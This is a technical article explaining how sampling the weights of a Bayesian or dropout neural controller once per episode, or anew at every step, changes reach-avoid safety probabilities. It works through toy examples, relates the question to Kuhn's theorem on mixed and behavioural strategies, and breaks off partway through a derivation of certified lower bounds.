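# Per-episode and per-step sampling of controller weights in probabilistic safety claims

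## Controllers with random weights and the probability of reaching a goal safely

A neural controller is a neural network that chooses a machine's actions, such as the steering angle of a car or the valve settings of a gas turbine. Most neural controllers have fixed weights, which are numbers inside the network that training adjusts and that don't change afterward. Controllers with random weights instead draw them from a probability distribution during operation, either once per run or before every action. Even with the same network and distribution, these two options can give the machine very different chances of reaching its goal without an accident. Anyone who estimates that chance, or proves a bound on it, has to know which option the result applies to.

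### The feedback loop

A controller works in a loop with the system it controls, which engineers call the plant. At each time step the plant is in some state; for a car this might be its position, heading and speed. The controller reads the state and outputs an action, the plant moves to a next state that depends on both, and the controller reads that one. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, write the loop as

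$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t), \qquad u_t \sim \pi(x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the state at step $t$, $u_t$ the action, $f$ the plant and $\pi$ the controller. The symbol $\sim$ allows for chance: the controller assigns each state a distribution over actions, and the action is a sample from it. One run of the loop, from a starting state to the end of the time horizon, is an episode.

Each action changes the state that the controller reads next, so checking the network's outputs one at a time cannot show whether an episode is safe. For example, a one-degree steering error is harmless if the next action corrects it but dangerous if the next twenty actions repeat it.

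### Networks with a distribution over their weights

A Bayesian neural network is a neural network whose weights follow a probability distribution rather than having fixed values. Its designer starts with a prior, a distribution over weights that seem plausible before seeing any data. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the training data to give a posterior, which gives more probability to weights that fit the data. Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a network of useful size, so practitioners approximate it. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo produces a list of sampled weight vectors, while variational inference fits a simpler distribution, usually a Gaussian. The controller draws its weights from the weight distribution $p(w)$, which is usually one of these approximations. Each draw $w$ gives an ordinary network, $\pi_w$, with one action for each state.

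Dropout is a cheaper route to something similar. It began as a training technique against overfitting, in which the program switches off random units of the network. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, showed that this training also fits an approximate posterior, that of a probabilistic model called a deep Gaussian process. In their notation the weights of layer $i$ are

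$$W_i = M_i \, \mathrm{diag}(z_{i,1}, z_{i,2}, \dots), \qquad z_{i,j} \in \{0, 1\},$$

where $M_i$ holds the trained values and each $z_{i,j}$ is a coin flip. A zero wipes out the column of $M_i$ that carries the output of unit $j$. The pattern of zeros and ones is the dropout mask, and since the mask fixes $W_i$, drawing a mask amounts to drawing weights. Monte Carlo dropout leaves the coin flips on after training. The user runs the same input through the network $T$ times with $T$ masks, averages the outputs, and reads their spread as a measure of uncertainty.

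Monte Carlo dropout may approximate Bayesian uncertainty poorly where training data is missing. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (*Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, 2025) fitted one-dimensional curves after removing all training data between −0.5 and 0.5. A Bayesian network and a Gaussian process both became less certain inside the gap and beyond the edges of the data, while Monte Carlo dropout had roughly the same spread everywhere. These are toy problems, and pooling several separately trained dropout networks brought the shape of the uncertainty closer to the Bayesian one. Still, a probability of safety computed over dropout masks is a probability under the distribution those masks define, which may be far too narrow in states that training never covered.

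### Why anyone runs such a controller

Controllers are usually given random weights to provide uncertainty estimates. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019) trained Bayesian networks to steer a simulated car from camera images. At each moment, they could estimate the probability that a random draw of the weights would steer within some small angle of the chosen action. When that probability is low, the car can slow down or hand control back to the driver.

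Exploration is another reason to randomize a controller's weights. In reinforcement learning a controller improves by trial and reward, so it has to try actions it would not otherwise take. In *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration*, Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues (2017) added Gaussian noise to the controller's weights at the start of each episode and kept it fixed until the end. The perturbed controller takes the same action whenever it returns to the same state, whereas noise added to the actions gives a different action on almost every visit. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, controllers using the other exploration methods kept flipping the robot over and wriggling forward on its back. The controllers with weight noise started out the same way but later stopped doing this.

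Recent work also keeps one sample for the whole episode. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) does this with a sampled network, and *Bayesian learning for the stochastic shortest path problem* (2026) does it with a sampled policy, on the grounds that resampling at every time step works less well. Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, applied the idea to language models, where each perturbed copy of the model writes whole answers. Their best variant raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 42.99 to 44.04 per cent for one model and from 45.37 to 46.88 per cent for the other.

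The argument that random weights improve robustness is weaker. Ashenafi, Sirichotiyakul and Satici (2022), in *Robustness of Control Design via Bayesian Learning*, studied a one-dimensional plant $\dot x = px + u$ with the controller $u = \theta x$, where the designer knows $p$ only roughly (mean 5, standard deviation 5). A designer who assumes $p = 5$ gets $\theta = -16.18$, while averaging the best $\theta$ over the distribution of $p$ gives $-17.05$. The loop is stable while $p + \theta < 0$, so the second controller tolerates values of $p$ up to 17.05 instead of 16.18. This gain is real but small, and it comes from using the average $\theta$, which requires no sampling at run time.

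### The reach-avoid probability

A car that never moves is safe, so safety alone makes a poor specification. The usual remedy is to require that the system reach a goal region $G$ within $N$ steps without first leaving a safe region $S$. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks*, take $G$ and $S$ to be disjoint and define the reach-avoid probability from a starting state $x_0$, in slightly simplified notation, as

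$$P(x_0) = \Pr\big[\,\text{for some } k \le N:\; x_k \in G \text{ and } x_j \in S \text{ for all } j < k\,\big].$$

The system must be in the goal at some step $k$ and in the safe region at every earlier step. What happens after the first arrival does not count, so a car that enters its parking bay and then rolls into the wall has still met the specification. The definition also places no condition on the system between time steps.

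The probability $\Pr$ is taken over every random quantity in the control loop, and it has no definite value until we specify when each one is sampled.

### Three ways to run the controller

Under per-episode sampling, the controller draws its weights at the start of an episode and keeps them until the end. Under per-step sampling, it draws new weights at every control step, independently of all earlier draws. An averaged controller combines the outputs from many weight draws into one action, such as the mean or the most likely class.

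*Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) compares three ways of choosing actions on one task, in which an agent must walk along a chain of states to a reward at the far end. The network had several output heads, each trained to estimate the value of every action separately, so picking a head at random stands in for drawing weights. Agents that kept one head for the whole episode learned long chains within the 2,000 episodes allowed, while agents that picked a new head at every step, or used the heads as an ensemble, did not. Reaching the end of a long chain requires making the same decision many times in a row, which rarely happens with independent draws. Gal and Ghahramani nevertheless used per-step sampling, running one fresh dropout pass for every action of a simulated agent. Their agent reached a given reward in 25 batches of training, compared with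 175 for a standard exploration rule.

For the formulas, let $T_w(X \mid x)$ be the probability that the next state lies in the set $X$ when the present state is $x$ and the weights are $w$. Let $R_w(x_0)$ be the reach-avoid probability when the weights stay at $w$ throughout. Per-episode sampling then gives

$$P_{\text{episode}}(x_0) = \int p(w)\, R_w(x_0)\, dw .$$

If only the weights are random, $R_w(x_0)$ is either 0 or 1, and the integral is the probability of drawing a controller that succeeds from $x_0$.

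Per-step sampling puts the integral somewhere else. It averages over the weights inside a single step,

$$\bar T(X \mid x) = \int p(w)\, T_w(X \mid x)\, dw ,$$

and $P_{\text{step}}(x_0)$ is the reach-avoid probability of the process that moves according to $\bar T$ at every step. No $w$ survives from one step to the next.

It is easy to confuse $\bar T$ with the averaged controller, since both "average over the weights". $\bar T$ is an average of probabilities of next states, and the action itself remains random. The averaged controller averages the actions, before the plant responds to them. With an exact average it is deterministic, and its reach-avoid probability is that of one ordinary controller. (If it averages a handful of new draws at each step, some randomness remains, and it shrinks as the handful grows.)

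Michelmore and colleagues give an example in which the schemes behave differently. An obstacle stands in the middle of the road, and half of the weight distribution steers left of it and half steers right. A car that keeps one draw of the weights can pass on one side. If it redraws at every step, it may turn left, then right, then left. If it takes the mean, it drives straight into the obstacle. Their own controller used the most likely class, which avoids this particular failure.

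### Why the order of integration matters

Consider one path of two steps, from $x_0$ through $x_1$ to $x_2$, and write $T_w(x' \mid x)$ for the probability of a single step from $x$ to $x'$ (a density, if the states are continuous). Per-episode sampling gives the path the probability

$$\int p(w)\, T_w(x_1 \mid x_0)\, T_w(x_2 \mid x_1)\, dw ,$$

whereas per-step sampling gives it $\bar T(x_1 \mid x_0)\, \bar T(x_2 \mid x_1)$. The first is an average of products and the second a product of averages. They differ by the covariance of the two factors under $p(w)$, that is, by how far the weights that make the first step likely also make the second step likely.

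The covariance can be positive or negative, and success can depend on paths of either kind. Keeping one draw of the weights for the whole episode helps when the task requires commitment, as at the obstacle. It hurts when each draw has its own error in a fixed direction, because that error builds up until the car leaves the road, while the errors of fresh draws at each step partly cancel. Neither probability can therefore safely replace the other, and they can differ greatly even in a tiny system.

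With a horizon of one step, the two schemes give the same probability because the controller acts once and so draws its weights once. For a start $x_0$ in $S$, both formulas reduce to $\int p(w)\, T_w(G \mid x_0)\, dw$.

The choice of sampling also affects which mathematical methods an analyst can use. Under per-step sampling the state is a Markov process, so the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. Reach-avoid theory has long relied on this property. *Sampling-based Approximations with Quantitative Performance for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problem* (2014) uses it to compute the probability of reaching the goal safely, working backwards from the last step. *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) considers systems with a random input that is independent and identically distributed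 from step to step, and weights redrawn at every step are an input of this kind.

When the weights $w$ are sampled once and kept for the whole episode, the state alone does not satisfy the Markov property. A car that has veered left three times probably has weights that make it veer left, which changes the odds for the fourth step even from the same state. An analyst can restore the Markov property by adding $w$ to the state as a component that never changes, or by solving the problem for each fixed $w$ and averaging the results.

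The same distinction appeared earlier in related fields. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes models in which an imagined opponent, "nature", picks the uncertain transition probabilities. Nature must repeat its choice whenever the same situation recurs under static uncertainty, but may choose again each time under dynamic uncertainty. For an important class of these models, the two give the same worst-case value. This result does not justify ignoring the distinction for controllers with random weights, because it concerns worst-case choices rather than averages over random draws. It also requires that nature's choice in one situation not restrict its choices in others, whereas a single weight vector fixes the controller's behaviour in every state.

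### Noise in the plant and the sensors

The weights are seldom the only source of randomness in the control loop. Wind can push a boat, for example, and camera images can be grainy. Both formulas include this noise in $T_w$, where it takes a new value at every step under either scheme. The schemes differ only in when $w$ is sampled. When Ashenafi and colleagues add measurement noise to their example, they average the cost in the per-episode order, first over the noise with the plant parameter $p$ held fixed, and then over $p$.

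The two kinds of randomness also differ in whether more data can reduce them. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2016), in *Learning and Policy Search in Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Bayesian Neural Networks*, attribute the spread of the weights to lack of knowledge and use a separate random input for unobserved disturbances, such as gusts. More training data can narrow the spread of the weights but does not make the gusts less variable.

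### Random controllers and random models of the plant

The network with random weights need not be the controller. The review *Integrating Bayesian methods with neural network--based model predictive control* (2025) covers networks that model the plant, among them a Bayesian model of a tendon-driven surgical robot, as well as networks that output the action, such as one that maps glucose readings straight to an insulin dose. Lechner and colleagues and Michelmore and colleagues study Bayesian controllers. Wicker and colleagues study a deterministic controller acting on a Bayesian model of the plant,

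$$x_k = f^w(x_{k-1}, u_{k-1}) + v_k, \qquad u_k = \pi_k(x_k),$$

with $v_k$ as separate noise. The two integral formulas carry over unchanged, since $T_w$ does not record whether $w$ sits in the controller or in the plant.

Sampling weights means something different for a controller than for a plant model. A controller with random weights draws them as the program runs, and an engineer can find out when by reading the code. Nothing in the physical plant draws weights. The distribution over a plant model's weights expresses ignorance about dynamics that presumably stay the same from one step to the next, so a single draw per episode is the more natural reading. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2023) adopts this reading, sampling the parameters first and then following a trajectory in the system they define. Wicker and colleagues instead redraw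 the model's weights at every time step, and state that they do.

A single derivation can also mix the two readings. Depeweg and colleagues, who likewise pair a Bayesian plant model with a deterministic controller, first write the expected cost of an episode with the model's weights integrated out separately at each step. On the next line, they equate this with an expression that has one integral over the weights for the whole episode, although the two generally differ when there is more than one step. Their algorithm follows the second expression, drawing one set of weights for each simulated run and keeping it throughout.

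## One small system worked through under each sampling scheme

Consider a machine that moves along a line. Its state is its position $x$, which starts at 0. Its controller is about the smallest network possible, a single weight $w$ that equals +1 or −1 with equal probability, and it outputs this weight as its action wherever the machine happens to be. The plant adds the action to the position,

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + w,$$

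and nothing else in the loop is random.

Under per-episode sampling, the machine draws $w$ once and walks in a straight line, either right or left. Under per-step sampling, it draws a new $w$ independently before every step, so its path is a random walk. The averaged controller applies the mean weight, 0, so the machine never moves.

The two sampling schemes always give the same probabilities over a single step, so testing the machine one step at a time won't distinguish them.

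### Dodging an obstacle

Suppose the machine is a car driving forward at constant speed, with $x$ as its sideways position. A wide obstacle stands ten steps ahead, and the car gets past if it is at least 6 from the centre after ten steps. (This is a reach-avoid problem if the state also includes the time, with the goal region made up of the far-out positions at step 10.)

A car that keeps one draw of the weights ends at +10 or −10 and always gets past the obstacle, while a car with the averaged controller is still at 0 and always hits it.

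For per-step sampling we have to count. Ten coin tosses give $2^{10} = 1024$ equally likely sequences. If $u$ of the draws are +1, the car ends at $u - (10 - u) = 2u - 10$, so it clears the obstacle on the right when $u$ is 8, 9 or 10. The number of such sequences is

$$\binom{10}{8} + \binom{10}{9} + \binom{10}{10} = 45 + 10 + 1 = 56 .$$

Another 56 clear it on the left, so the probability of success is $112/1024 \approx 0.109$.

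Most of this comes from the difference in variance. After $N$ steps, the position has variance $N^2$ if the car keeps its draw, but only $N$ if it redraws at every step, because independent steps partly cancel. At $N = 10$, the typical distance from the centre is therefore 10 if the car keeps its draw and about 3.2 if it redraws, and the task requires a distance of 6.

### Staying in a corridor

The system now has walls at +11 and −11, and a run succeeds if the machine goes 20 steps without touching either. The averaged controller succeeds with probability 1 because it stays at 0. A machine that keeps one draw for the whole episode always reaches a wall at step 11, so its probability of success is 0.

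Under per-step sampling a path can touch a wall and come back, so the final position doesn't settle whether the episode failed. The reflection principle gets around this. Take any path that reaches +11 and, from the first time it does so, reverse every later step. A path that would have ended above 11 now ends equally far below it, and reversing the same steps again restores the original. So among the paths that touch +11, as many end below 11 as above it. None ends exactly on 11, because the position after 20 steps is always even. The number of paths that touch +11 is thus twice the number that end at 12 or more, which takes at least 16 draws of +1:

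$$2\left[\binom{20}{16} + \binom{20}{17} + \binom{20}{18} + \binom{20}{19} + \binom{20}{20}\right] = 2 \times 6196 = 12{,}392 .$$

The same number of paths touch −11. No path touches both walls, since that would take at least 33 steps. In total, 24,784 of the $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ paths fail, so the machine succeeds with probability about 0.976.

| Task | Per-episode | Per-step | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
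| Dodge the obstacle | 1 | 0.109 | 0 |
| Stay in the corridor | 0 | 0.976 | 1 |

So neither scheme's probability bounds the other's in general. A proof that the system stays in the corridor with probability at least 0.97 under per-step sampling would be correct, but it would not apply to the same network run with one draw per episode, which always crashes. The per-step figure also need not lie between the per-episode and averaged figures. If the task is to finish between 2 and 4 from the centre after ten steps, the per-step probability is $660/1024 \approx 0.645$, while the other two are both 0.

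The same thing happens when the random quantity sits in a model of the plant. Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, compare two versions of a system that drifts back towards zero,

$$x_{k+1} = 0.95\,x_k + \theta + v_k ,$$

where $v_k$ is ordinary noise and $\theta$ is an uncertain offset with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $\theta$ is constant, the system settles around $20\,\theta$, so in the long run the offset contributes a standard deviation of $20\,\sigma$. If the simulation redraws $\theta$ at every step, the contribution is only about $3.2\,\sigma$. Both versions have the same distribution for any single step. In 20,000 simulated runs of each, the redrawn version had a significantly smaller spread.

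Many published prediction methods implicitly make the equivalent of this redraw. Hewing and colleagues identify it in work on Gaussian processes, which are distributions over functions that engineers fit to data from a plant. Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022), in *The Past Does Matter*, likewise found that earlier work had wrongly treated successive states as independent. Critics usually object that this assumption makes predictions overconfident, but for a safety probability the direction of the error depends on the task. If the true offset is constant, assuming fresh draws overestimates the safety of a machine that has to stay in a corridor and underestimates the safety of one that has to get out of the way.

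### A condition under which the order is known

There is one common-looking situation in which per-episode sampling always does at least as well. Suppose that each step succeeds with a chance $s(w)$ that depends only on the weights. The state, the time and the outcomes of earlier steps make no difference. An episode succeeds if all $N$ steps do. Then

$$P_{\text{episode}} = \mathbb{E}\big[s(w)^N\big] \;\ge\; \big(\mathbb{E}[s(w)]\big)^N = P_{\text{step}},$$

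where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the weight distribution. This is an instance of Jensen's inequality: for a function that curves upward, as $s^N$ does between 0 and 1, the average of the function's values is at least the function's value at the average. With two steps the gap between the two sides is exactly the variance of $s(w)$, so the schemes agree only if all draws are equally reliable.

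Per-episode and per-step sampling can give very different probabilities of completing an episode without failure. Suppose 99 per cent of draws never fail and 1 per cent always fail. Under per-episode sampling, the controller keeps one draw and completes 100 steps with probability 0.99. Under per-step sampling, it needs a good draw at every step, which has probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.366$. Over 1,000 steps, the per-episode probability is still 0.99, but the per-step probability falls to about 0.00004. Both schemes have a 1 per cent chance of failure on the first step, but per-episode sampling concentrates the failures in one episode out of a hundred, while per-step sampling spreads them so widely that nearly two thirds of 100-step episodes contain at least one.

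When the condition holds, a certified lower bound for per-step sampling is also valid for a controller that samples its weights once per episode, though it may be very loose. The reverse is unsafe because a lower bound certified for per-episode sampling may be too high for per-step sampling.

The condition is easy to break. In the corridor, whether the next step hits a wall depends on the position, and the order reverses. Dependence on time can also reverse it. For example, a road might have a left bend followed by a right bend, with half of the draws able to take only left bends and the other half only right bends. A controller that keeps its draw always fails at one bend, whereas fresh draws get through both with probability 1/4.

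Even when a draw's chance of success varies over time, per-episode sampling gives at least as high a probability of success as per-step sampling if the draws can be ranked so that a better draw is at least as likely to succeed at every step. Such a ranking seems plausible for a controller whose bad draws are simply broken. It's much less plausible for steering, where errors have a direction and a draw that helps in one bend hurts in the next.

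### What redrawing forgets

If the car moves right on the first step of the dodge task, then $w = +1$. Per-step sampling doesn't use this information, so it draws −1 at the next step half the time. This is the only difference between the two schemes, and conditioning each draw on the car's earlier moves recovers per-episode sampling exactly.

To see this for two steps, use the transition probabilities $T_w$ for fixed weights and their average $\bar T$. Once the system has moved from $x_0$ to $x_1$, Bayes' rule updates the weight distribution to

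$$p(w \mid x_0, x_1) = \frac{p(w)\, T_w(x_1 \mid x_0)}{\bar T(x_1 \mid x_0)} .$$

Now let the controller redraw its weights from this updated distribution and take the second step. The path has probability

$$\bar T(x_1 \mid x_0) \int p(w \mid x_0, x_1)\, T_w(x_2 \mid x_1)\, dw = \int p(w)\, T_w(x_1 \mid x_0)\, T_w(x_2 \mid x_1)\, dw ,$$

because the denominator of Bayes' rule cancels the first factor. The right-hand side is the per-episode probability of the path. The cancellation repeats at every later step, so a per-episode draw is equivalent to redrawing at each step from $p(w \mid \text{states and actions so far})$. For a network that gives one action per state, the update is simple to describe: it discards every draw that would have acted differently at some point in the record, and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

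A case with gradual learning makes the mechanism easier to watch. Let the chance $s(w)$ from the previous condition be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first step succeeds with probability 1/2. A success makes the better draws more likely, so the second step succeeds with probability 2/3, the third with probability 3/4, and so on. Ten successes in a row have probability

$$\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{2}{3} \cdot \frac{3}{4} \cdots \frac{10}{11} = \frac{1}{11} \approx 0.091 ,$$

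which is also what $\mathbb{E}[s^{10}]$ gives directly. Per-step sampling stays at 1/2 for every step and ends up with $1/1024$.

Nobody would build a neural controller this way, since storing one draw of the weights is far easier than updating a distribution over all of them. The history-dependent version is useful for a Gaussian process, because each sample is an entire function and no computer can store its value at every point. Hewing and colleagues therefore simulate a trajectory by drawing each next state conditional on all the earlier states in that run. This is exact, but the computation grows with the cube of the horizon. Their faster method approximates the process by a weighted sum of fixed functions and draws those weights once and keeps them, and its computation grows only linearly. On their small examples, as few as ten functions gave almost the same results as the exact method.

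### Mixed and behavioural strategies

Game theorists encountered this problem in the 1950s. A pure strategy fixes a player's action in every situation. *Different Strokes in Randomised Strategies* (Main and Randour, 2022) describes two natural ways to randomise. A player using a mixed strategy picks a pure strategy at random before the game and follows it to the end, while a player using a behavioural strategy randomises separately at each decision.

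Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that mixed and behavioural strategies are equally powerful for a player with perfect recall, meaning one who never forgets what they have observed or done. For every mixed strategy, such a player has a behavioural strategy that gives each course of play the same probability as the mixed strategy does. Kuhn's proof covered finite games, and Aumann's *Mixed and behavior strategies in infinite extensive games* (1964) extended the result to infinite ones. The extension matters here because a distribution over real-valued weights usually contains infinitely many different controllers. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) proves a version for players who may be unaware of parts of the game.

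The proof constructs the behavioural strategy explicitly. After a history $h$, it chooses action $a$ with probability

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{the pure strategy agrees with } h \text{ and then plays } a)}{\Pr(\text{the pure strategy agrees with } h)} ,$$

where $\Pr$ refers to the player's random pick before the game. This is the posterior redraw of the last section in other notation. A network with fixed weights is a pure strategy, and a per-episode draw is a mixed one.

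Per-step sampling is a behavioural strategy whose probabilities depend only on the present state. The behavioural strategy in Kuhn's theorem has to use the whole history in general, so the theorem does not make the two sampling schemes interchangeable.

In the dodge task, the controller needs no memory beyond the position, since a car to the right of centre must have drawn +1. But if gusts can blow the car across the centre line, the position no longer identifies the draw, so the controller has to remember its first action. Larger networks are harder because many draws can give the same action, and the controller must keep track of which draws remain possible. Main and Randour work out how much memory this takes for finite-memory strategies. Their behavioural substitute records whether each strategy the player might have picked at the start is still consistent with the play. For $n$ fixed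 networks, this can require $2^n$ memory states. They also prove that some mixed strategies have no substitute that avoids this kind of exponential growth.

The theorem also works in the other direction, and this explains the corridor. A machine that tosses a coin before each of 20 steps behaves exactly like one that picks one of $2^{20}$ written plans at the start and follows it. So some mixed strategy does stay in the corridor with probability 0.976. But only two of those plans, all right and all left, correspond to a fixed weight, and both hit a wall. A draw from the weight distribution selects among the controllers that the network can represent, which may be a small and unsuitable part of all possible plans. (Without a time limit, Main and Randour point out, imitating the coin takes infinitely many plans, and infinitely many of these would themselves need infinite memory.)

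A well-known puzzle has the same structure. In Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, a driver heads home at night along a highway with two exits that look alike, and cannot remember whether the first has already gone by. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and driving past both leads to a motel (payoff 1). Any plan made in advance has to treat both exits alike, so the driver either always exits and gets 0 or always continues and gets 1. Picking between these plans at random before leaving cannot yield more than 1 on average. Suppose instead that the driver randomises afresh at each exit and continues with probability $q$. The expected payoff is

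$$4q(1-q) + q^2 ,$$

which is highest at $q = 2/3$, where it equals 4/3. The driver then gets home with probability 2/9, and no plan fixed at the start ever achieves that.

A network with fixed weights and no memory faces the driver's problem whenever the right action depends on something its input doesn't reveal. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that fresh randomisation can beat every pure strategy only in problems like this, where the decision maker cannot distinguish an earlier point on a path from a later one. If the driver can count exits, the advantage disappears. The corridor machine likewise does best with no randomness, because alternating right and left steps keeps it within distance 1 of the centre forever.

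That holds beyond these examples. *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (Main and Randour, 2025) proves that in Markov decision processes, the standard model of choosing actions under chance, any randomised strategy has a pure one with at least as high an expected payoff, provided that expected payoffs are finite and the pure strategy may use memory. A reach-avoid probability is a payoff of this type. Randomness becomes useful when several payoffs have to be balanced, and then it is enough to pick a pure strategy at random once, at the start, from a set containing at most one more strategy than there are payoffs. In the paper's example, a commuter wants to be on time more than 90 per cent of the time and keep the average journey under 27 time units. No pure strategy meets both conditions, but the commuter can meet them by choosing at random, at the outset, between always waiting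 for the train and giving up on it after two attempts and taking the bicycle.

### The control rate

Return to the dodge task and run the controller twice as fast. The car now takes 20 steps of length 1/2 in the time it used to take 10 steps of length 1, and the obstacle has not moved. Keeping one draw still succeeds with probability 1. Under per-step sampling the car must now be at least 12 half-steps from the centre after 20 tosses, and the corridor count has already supplied the number of such paths, 6,196 on each side. The probability is

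$$\frac{2 \times 6196}{2^{20}} \approx 0.012 ,$$

down from 0.109. Doubling the rate again, to 40 steps of length 1/4, brings it to about 0.0002.

With $m$ steps in place of each original one, the final position has variance $10/m$, so the car's random motion fades as the controller speeds up. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent bounded quantities, puts the success probability below $2e^{-1.8m}$. The corridor figure moves just as steadily in the other direction, from 0.976 to 0.999 at the first doubling. Both are approaching the values for the averaged controller, 0 and 1. (Flow-matching policies, which build up each action in many small internal steps, have a variance theorem of their own on this point.)

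Jia, Ouyang and Zhang (2025) prove a general result behind this in *Accuracy of Discretely Sampled Stochastic Policies in Continuous-time Reinforcement Learning*. Their plant evolves continuously, while the controller samples an action at discrete times and holds it until the next. As the interval between samples shrinks, the distribution of the state approaches that of a plant whose response is averaged over the random actions. For sufficiently smooth systems, the error in the expected value of a smooth function of the state is at most proportional to the interval. When the actions don't affect the size of the plant's noise, a stronger form of convergence holds, which they describe as a law of large numbers in time. Their rate doesn't apply directly to success in the dodge task, because a yes-or-no outcome isn't a smooth function of the state, but the mechanism is the same.

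The limit is an average of the plant's responses, and it matches the averaged controller in this example only because the plant adds the action. If the plant added the square of the action instead, both weights would push the car to the right at full speed, but the averaged controller would still leave it at 0.

A per-step probability therefore belongs to a particular control rate, and an engineer who raises the rate has to compute it again. What matters physically is how long each draw lasts. If the faster car keeps every draw for two steps, its probability of passing the obstacle goes back to 0.109. At the original rate, holding each draw for longer gives a range of controllers between the two schemes:

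| Steps per draw | Dodge (10 steps) | Corridor (20 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.109 | 0.976 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.869 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 |

López and Cruz (2026), in *Fade to... Red?*, ran a similar experiment on a simulated robot arm. They drove the arm with random noise alone, in episodes of 50 steps, and varied only how strongly successive noise values were correlated, keeping the distribution at each step the same. The gripper's greatest distance from its starting point averaged 24.5 cm with independent values, 47.0 cm with moderately correlated ("pink") noise, and 61.4 cm with strongly correlated ("red") noise. The motion also became much smoother as the correlation increased. The drawback, as the corridor example suggests, is that strongly correlated noise can push a robot into the limits of its workspace.

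When López and Cruz trained controllers with such noise, the best choice again depended on the task. Controllers learned to move the gripper to a target more efficiently with 44 of the 48 correlated schemes than with independent noise, but with 15 of the 48 they learned to pick up and place a block significantly more slowly. López and Cruz also tried a method that draws a random matrix once per episode and uses it to perturb the actions as a function of the state, much like a per-episode weight draw. Averaged over four tasks, controllers learned less efficiently with this method than with independent noise, which is some evidence against assuming that the longest-lasting draw is best for exploration.

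## Certified bounds when a learned plant model redraws its weights at every step

Counting paths works for a machine with two possible weights, but a robot with a learned model of its dynamics needs an algorithm. *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021) introduced an algorithm that computes certified lower bounds on reach-avoid probabilities. A 2023 paper by Wicker and colleagues extended it with new ways to design the controller and more experiments. Both papers pair a deterministic controller with a Bayesian model of the plant, and the bounds assume that this model draws new weights at every step.

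### One step with the weights integrated out

The network $f^w$ takes the present state $x$ and the action $u$ and predicts the next state, to which the model adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate. For fixed weights, the next state therefore has a normal distribution centred on $f^w(x,u)$. Averaging over the weight distribution gives the density

$$p(x' \mid x, u) = \int \mathcal{N}\big(x' \mid f^w(x,u),\, \sigma^2 I\big)\, p(w)\, dw .$$

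Integrating this density over a set $X$ gives the probability that the next state is in $X$. When $u$ is the controller's action $\pi_k(x)$, this probability is the averaged transition probability $\bar T(X \mid x)$ from the first section.

Wicker and colleagues then switch the order of the two integrals, first finding the probability of landing in $X$ for each $w$ and then averaging over $w$. The value stays the same, but the problem is now about weights instead of states, because they need to find how much of the weight distribution sends this state into $X$. Their algorithm computes a lower bound on this amount.

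### Working backwards from the last step

Let $V_k(x)$ be the probability of success for a system that is in state $x$ at step $k$. At the final step $N$ this is 1 inside the goal region $G$ and 0 elsewhere. At earlier steps,

$$V_k(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \in G,\\[2pt] \displaystyle\int V_{k+1}(x')\, p(x' \mid x, \pi_k(x))\, dx' & \text{if } x \in S,\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

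This is a backward recursion, and after $N$ rounds it gives $V_0(x_0) = P_{\text{step}}(x_0)$. For the corridor machine, where the goal is to still be inside after 20 steps, the value at each position is the average of its two neighbours' values one step later. After 20 rounds, the recursion gives the 0.976 from the last section.

For a neural network, the integral has no closed form, and there are infinitely many states, so Wicker and colleagues compute a provable lower bound on $V_k$ instead of its exact value.

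### From exact values to lower bounds

They divide the safe region and the goal into small cells and compute one number $K_k(q)$ for each cell $q$ and step $k$. It starts at 1 for goal cells and 0 for all others at step $N$. Suppose the values $K_{k+1}$ are already available. The analyst picks thresholds $0 = v_0 < v_1 < \dots < v_r = 1$ and asks which weights send the cell to places whose value lies between two neighbouring thresholds:

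$$H_i = \Big\{ w : v_{i-1} \le K_{k+1}\big(\text{cell of } f^w(x, \pi_k(x)) + \gamma\big) \le v_i \;\text{ for all } x \in q,\ \gamma \in [-\epsilon, \epsilon]^n \Big\} .$$

Here $n$ is the dimension of the state and $\gamma$ stands for the noise. A weight vector belongs to $H_i$ only if it works for every state in the cell and every noise value in the box. Gaussian noise can take any value, so some cut-off is necessary. Wicker and colleagues choose $\epsilon$ so that each coordinate of the noise stays within it with probability $\eta = 0.99$, and they count everything outside as failure. For a cell in the safe region the recursion is then

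$$K_k(q) = \eta^n \sum_{i=1}^{r} v_{i-1} \int_{H_i} p(w)\, dw .$$

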